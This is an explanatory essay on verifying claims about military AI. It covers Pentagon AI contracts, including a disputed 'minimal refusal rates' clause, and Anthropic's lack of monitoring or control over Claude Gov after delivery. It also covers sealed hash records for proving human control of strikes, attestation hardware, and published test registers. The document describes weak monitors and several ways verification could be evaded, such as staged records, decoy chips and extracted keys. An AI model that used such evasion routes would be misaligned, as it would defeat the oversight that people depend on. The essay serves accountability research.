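| Leaked memo | Claims about the version its author examined | That specific faults existed on a given date | Somebody chose what to leak, and the faults may be gone |
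| Test summary | Claims of accuracy in the tested conditions | The same claims, if the scoring is public | It often omits the scoring or the conditions |
| Contract | Claims about what the parties agreed | What each side promised | A promise is not performance |
| Product manual | Claims that a control is compulsory | That a feature exists | It does not show the customer's settings |

This ranking depends on what the author could see, what consequences they would face for a mistake, and whether anyone with inside knowledge had a reason to contradict them. The inspector general's auditors could demand the access forms for the Advana data store, but a reader of Palantir's manual has no such power. The order also changes with the claim. If a vendor says that its contract forbids a certain use, the signed contract is better evidence than any audit.

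Readers should also check whether two sources are really separate. Ten news articles that repeat one company statement are no stronger than the statement.

### The Intercept's contract files

In September 2026, the US news site The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents it obtained by suing the Department of Defense under freedom of information law. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes July 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and their later amendments.

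The most disputed passage is in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's deal. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which the amendment defines as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI appears to agree to an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026.

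Three weeks later, OpenAI said publicly that it was not giving the department "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It also said it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

These two descriptions could both be true of the same model. The Intercept notes that the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, a refusal that a military customer would want removed. A model could accept such requests and still refuse to help track protesters. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. She may be right, but the released text does not specify which requests the model should accept or how few refusals count as minimal. The model's refusal rates for lawful military requests and for requests that cross OpenAI's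 red lines would be much more informative than either description.

OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to the wording. It said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that the department had removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it.

The government's account changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it "was not the final version" and that the correct document would follow, without giving a date. No corrected version seems to have appeared since. A department spokesman said the phrase was not in any "active" contract with OpenAI. This denial is weaker than OpenAI's "never" because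 it does not rule out an earlier contract that is no longer in force.

The files establish that the department wanted a model that rarely refuses, since OpenAI attributes the wording to the department. They do not establish whether OpenAI accepted the wording or delivered such a model, or how any of its models responds to a forbidden request. The signatures of 6 February show agreement to some version of P00003, but it is unclear which one. A signed copy containing the phrase would refute OpenAI's denial. If the phrase were missing, that would support the denial, but OpenAI could still have supplied a model that rarely refuses.

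The version of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under it. It also blacked out a section called "System Oversight". The documents released about Google and xAI contain no such section, but this proves little, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks. Unlike journalists, members of the congressional defence committees can ask to read the blacked-out pages in private.

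The undisputed pages show that all four companies agreed to advise the department on AI strategy and to forecast the risks of future models. This advice may be useful, but it is not independent verification of safety claims. The agreements also allowed the companies to receive benchmark datasets for military uses, and the files do not show whether the department later graded their models on the same data.

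The Intercept discloses that it sued OpenAI in 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. That gives readers a reason to consult the documents as well as the reporting.

### What Anthropic can see on classified networks

Court cases sometimes bring out technical facts that neither a company nor a defence ministry would normally publish. In Anthropic's lawsuit over its exclusion from the department's supply chain, Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, gave a detailed account in a declaration of what Anthropic can see and change after delivery. False statements in such declarations can be prosecuted as perjury.

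The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026, describes Anthropic's access to Claude Gov, its model for national security users. Once Anthropic delivers the model to the department or a main contractor, it cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

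The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, and Anthropic does not carry out or supervise those tests.

Ramasamy works for one of the parties, so his word alone would deserve some caution. But the government, which controls the networks and had a strong reason to contradict him, submitted no evidence to rebut him on access. It also relied on his description of the department's testing for its own argument. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had written on 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable or alter Claude during military operations, and he made a similar argument in a declaration on 17 March. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The judge treated Ramasamy's declaration as background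 and did not need it to reach a conclusion about the designation.

In April, Anthropic also told an appeals court in Washington that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), but this adds little because the company was repeating its own claim. The court's decision is more useful evidence because it went against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates.

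This evidence would refute any claim that Anthropic monitors how the armed forces use Claude Gov. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike on the school in Minab, he said he did not know, which is consistent with this evidence.

The declaration does not show that the department's tests are any good. It also does not cover OpenAI, which says it runs its own safeguards in the cloud, or Palantir, which may have much more access to its platform than Anthropic has to a model inside that platform.

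The case also shows why readers should check who wrote an official risk assessment. The department's rules required the assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

### Proving human control with sealed records

Documents like these rarely reveal what happened in a particular strike. Suppose a state's drone destroys a lorry, and another state alleges that the drone chose the target by itself. The first state may want to prove, without releasing its video, that a person gave the order.

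Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way to do this. Both are physicists and members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous mode, because adding one might take only a software switch. Under the treaty they had in mind, states would instead keep evidence of human control for each attack. For the drone and the lorry, it would work like this:

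1. The operator and the commander unlock the control console with physical keys that carry their identity codes.
2. The console records the video and other data shown to the operator, the operator's commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands and screen.
3. When the operator orders the strike, the system saves the stretch of recording that leads up to and includes the order. The state keeps this record.
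4. A device called a "glass box", whose design is open to inspection, stores the time of the order and a hash of the record, the same kind of digital fingerprint that can identify a software version.
5. The glass box sends the hash and the time to a second box on the drone, which separately records when the weapon fired.
6. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check the boxes and copy the hashes. They do not see the video.
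7. If somebody questions the strike, the inspectors ask for the record, recalculate its hash and compare the two. They also check that the order came before the shot.

A match would prove that nobody had altered the record since the strike. The data on the drone would show that it had been in contact with that console. The record would also preserve what the operator saw, which ordinary logs often omit. It could not prove that the operator thought about the decision, although a video of the operator glancing at the screen for two seconds would suggest that they gave it little thought.

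In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An operator could lend someone a key. A state could also stage the scene by letting software choose the lorry and signal the operator when to press the button. The hash would still match, because the record would be genuine. Other ways to cheat include using an unregistered drone with no glass box, or claiming to have lost an embarrassing record. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore add routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and store such weapons. They expect national intelligence agencies to notice any secret programme large enough to be a strategic threat.

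Hashes can also reveal secrets if the data behind them is easy to guess. Gubrud and Altmann say that stolen hashes would reveal only gibberish, which is true for a long video. But a state that wanted to disclose only the coordinates of a strike would need to hash them separately, and an enemy could then hash every plausible location until one matched. Adding a long random number to the coordinates before hashing them prevents this.

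Hashes and time stamps are ordinary technology, but Gubrud and Altmann called their scheme a "conceptual sketch", and no armed force seems to have announced a trial. No treaty organisation exists to carry out the inspections either. A country could start without one by depositing its hashes with a court or its parliament's auditors, who could check a disputed record years later.

### Hardware that confirms which software is running

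A sealed record covers one order, but outsiders may also want to know whether the platform in service is the version that passed the tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes special hardware that could help establish this. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work.

One proposal would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read everything going in and out. This processor would use a secret key to sign statements about what the chip is doing, and anyone with the matching public key could check that a signature is genuine. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the hardware would erase the secret key and could no longer sign anything. The design would be public so that rival states could look for hidden weaknesses.

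For the tool that recommends lorries as targets, the processor could sign a statement that it is running files with a certain hash. If the hash matched the one that testers recorded for the approved version, outsiders would know that nobody had changed those files, without seeing the model or any targets. If the files included the settings, the signature would also show that the approval step was still on. It would not show whether the tool was accurate or whether officers checked its recommendations.

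Petrie and colleagues consider checks on military systems such as drones more speculative than most other uses they describe for such hardware. They say it would be very difficult to prevent the owner from swapping the chip for another when a war began. The owner could also leave the approved chip running as a decoy while a different computer operated the system. A skilled attacker might extract the secret key, or a manufacturer might keep a copy of it. The enclosure would have to withstand attacks by governments, and Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may be less secure.

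Cloud companies already use part of this idea in confidential computing, in which hardware encrypts a customer's work and provides some proof of what is running. According to Petrie and colleagues, as of April 2025 the versions for AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, which large models usually need. The complete design was still a proposal. It would probably be easier to try on a server in a headquarters than on a drone, because inspectors could visit the server and trace its cables.

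### The least a government could publish

A government can tell the public more about its tests without new hardware. Publishing six facts about each test would let outsiders judge what an approval covers. The entry below uses the invented evidence for the lorry tool.

| Fact | Example entry | Protecting secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Officers using the tool approve on average at most 1 civilian lorry in every 10,000 examined | Leave out the sensors and data sources |
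| Who tested it | The army's operational test team, with a budget outside the programme office | Name the organisation, not its staff |
| Version | Version 4.2, with the hash of its files | The hash identifies the files without describing them |
| Conditions | Clear days, June to September, one region | Keep the region secret |
| Result | Both error rates within their limits, one challenge open, second source of intelligence required | Leave out exact error rates and details of the challenge |
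| Expiry date | 30 September, or any change of version | None needed |

The conditions in which units may use the tool are the hardest to publish safely. An enemy who learns that the army has approved the tool only for clear days may wait for rain. A long list of entries like this one also raises the worry that led the Pentagon's test office to take its annual reports offline. A government with that worry could publish only whether the tests covered all those conditions, and show the details to a parliamentary committee.

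It could also publish a hash of the full test plan before the test and a hash of the full report afterwards. Neither hash would reveal the file's contents if the file included a long random number. If a strike went wrong two years later, a court or committee with access to the secret files could check that nobody had lowered the pass mark or rewritten the result.

A public list of test results has to include failures, because a reader who sees one pass cannot tell whether it was the only attempt or the twentieth. The government could give each test a public number before it starts and later report whether the platform passed, failed or never finished, so that readers could easily spot a missing result.

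Outsiders could use such a list to catch some false claims. If a minister said in November that the army used only tested software, and the lorry tool's last entry had expired on 30 September, a journalist could ask whether officers were still using the tool. But outsiders could not confirm from the list that the tool is safe, because they would still have to trust the testers.
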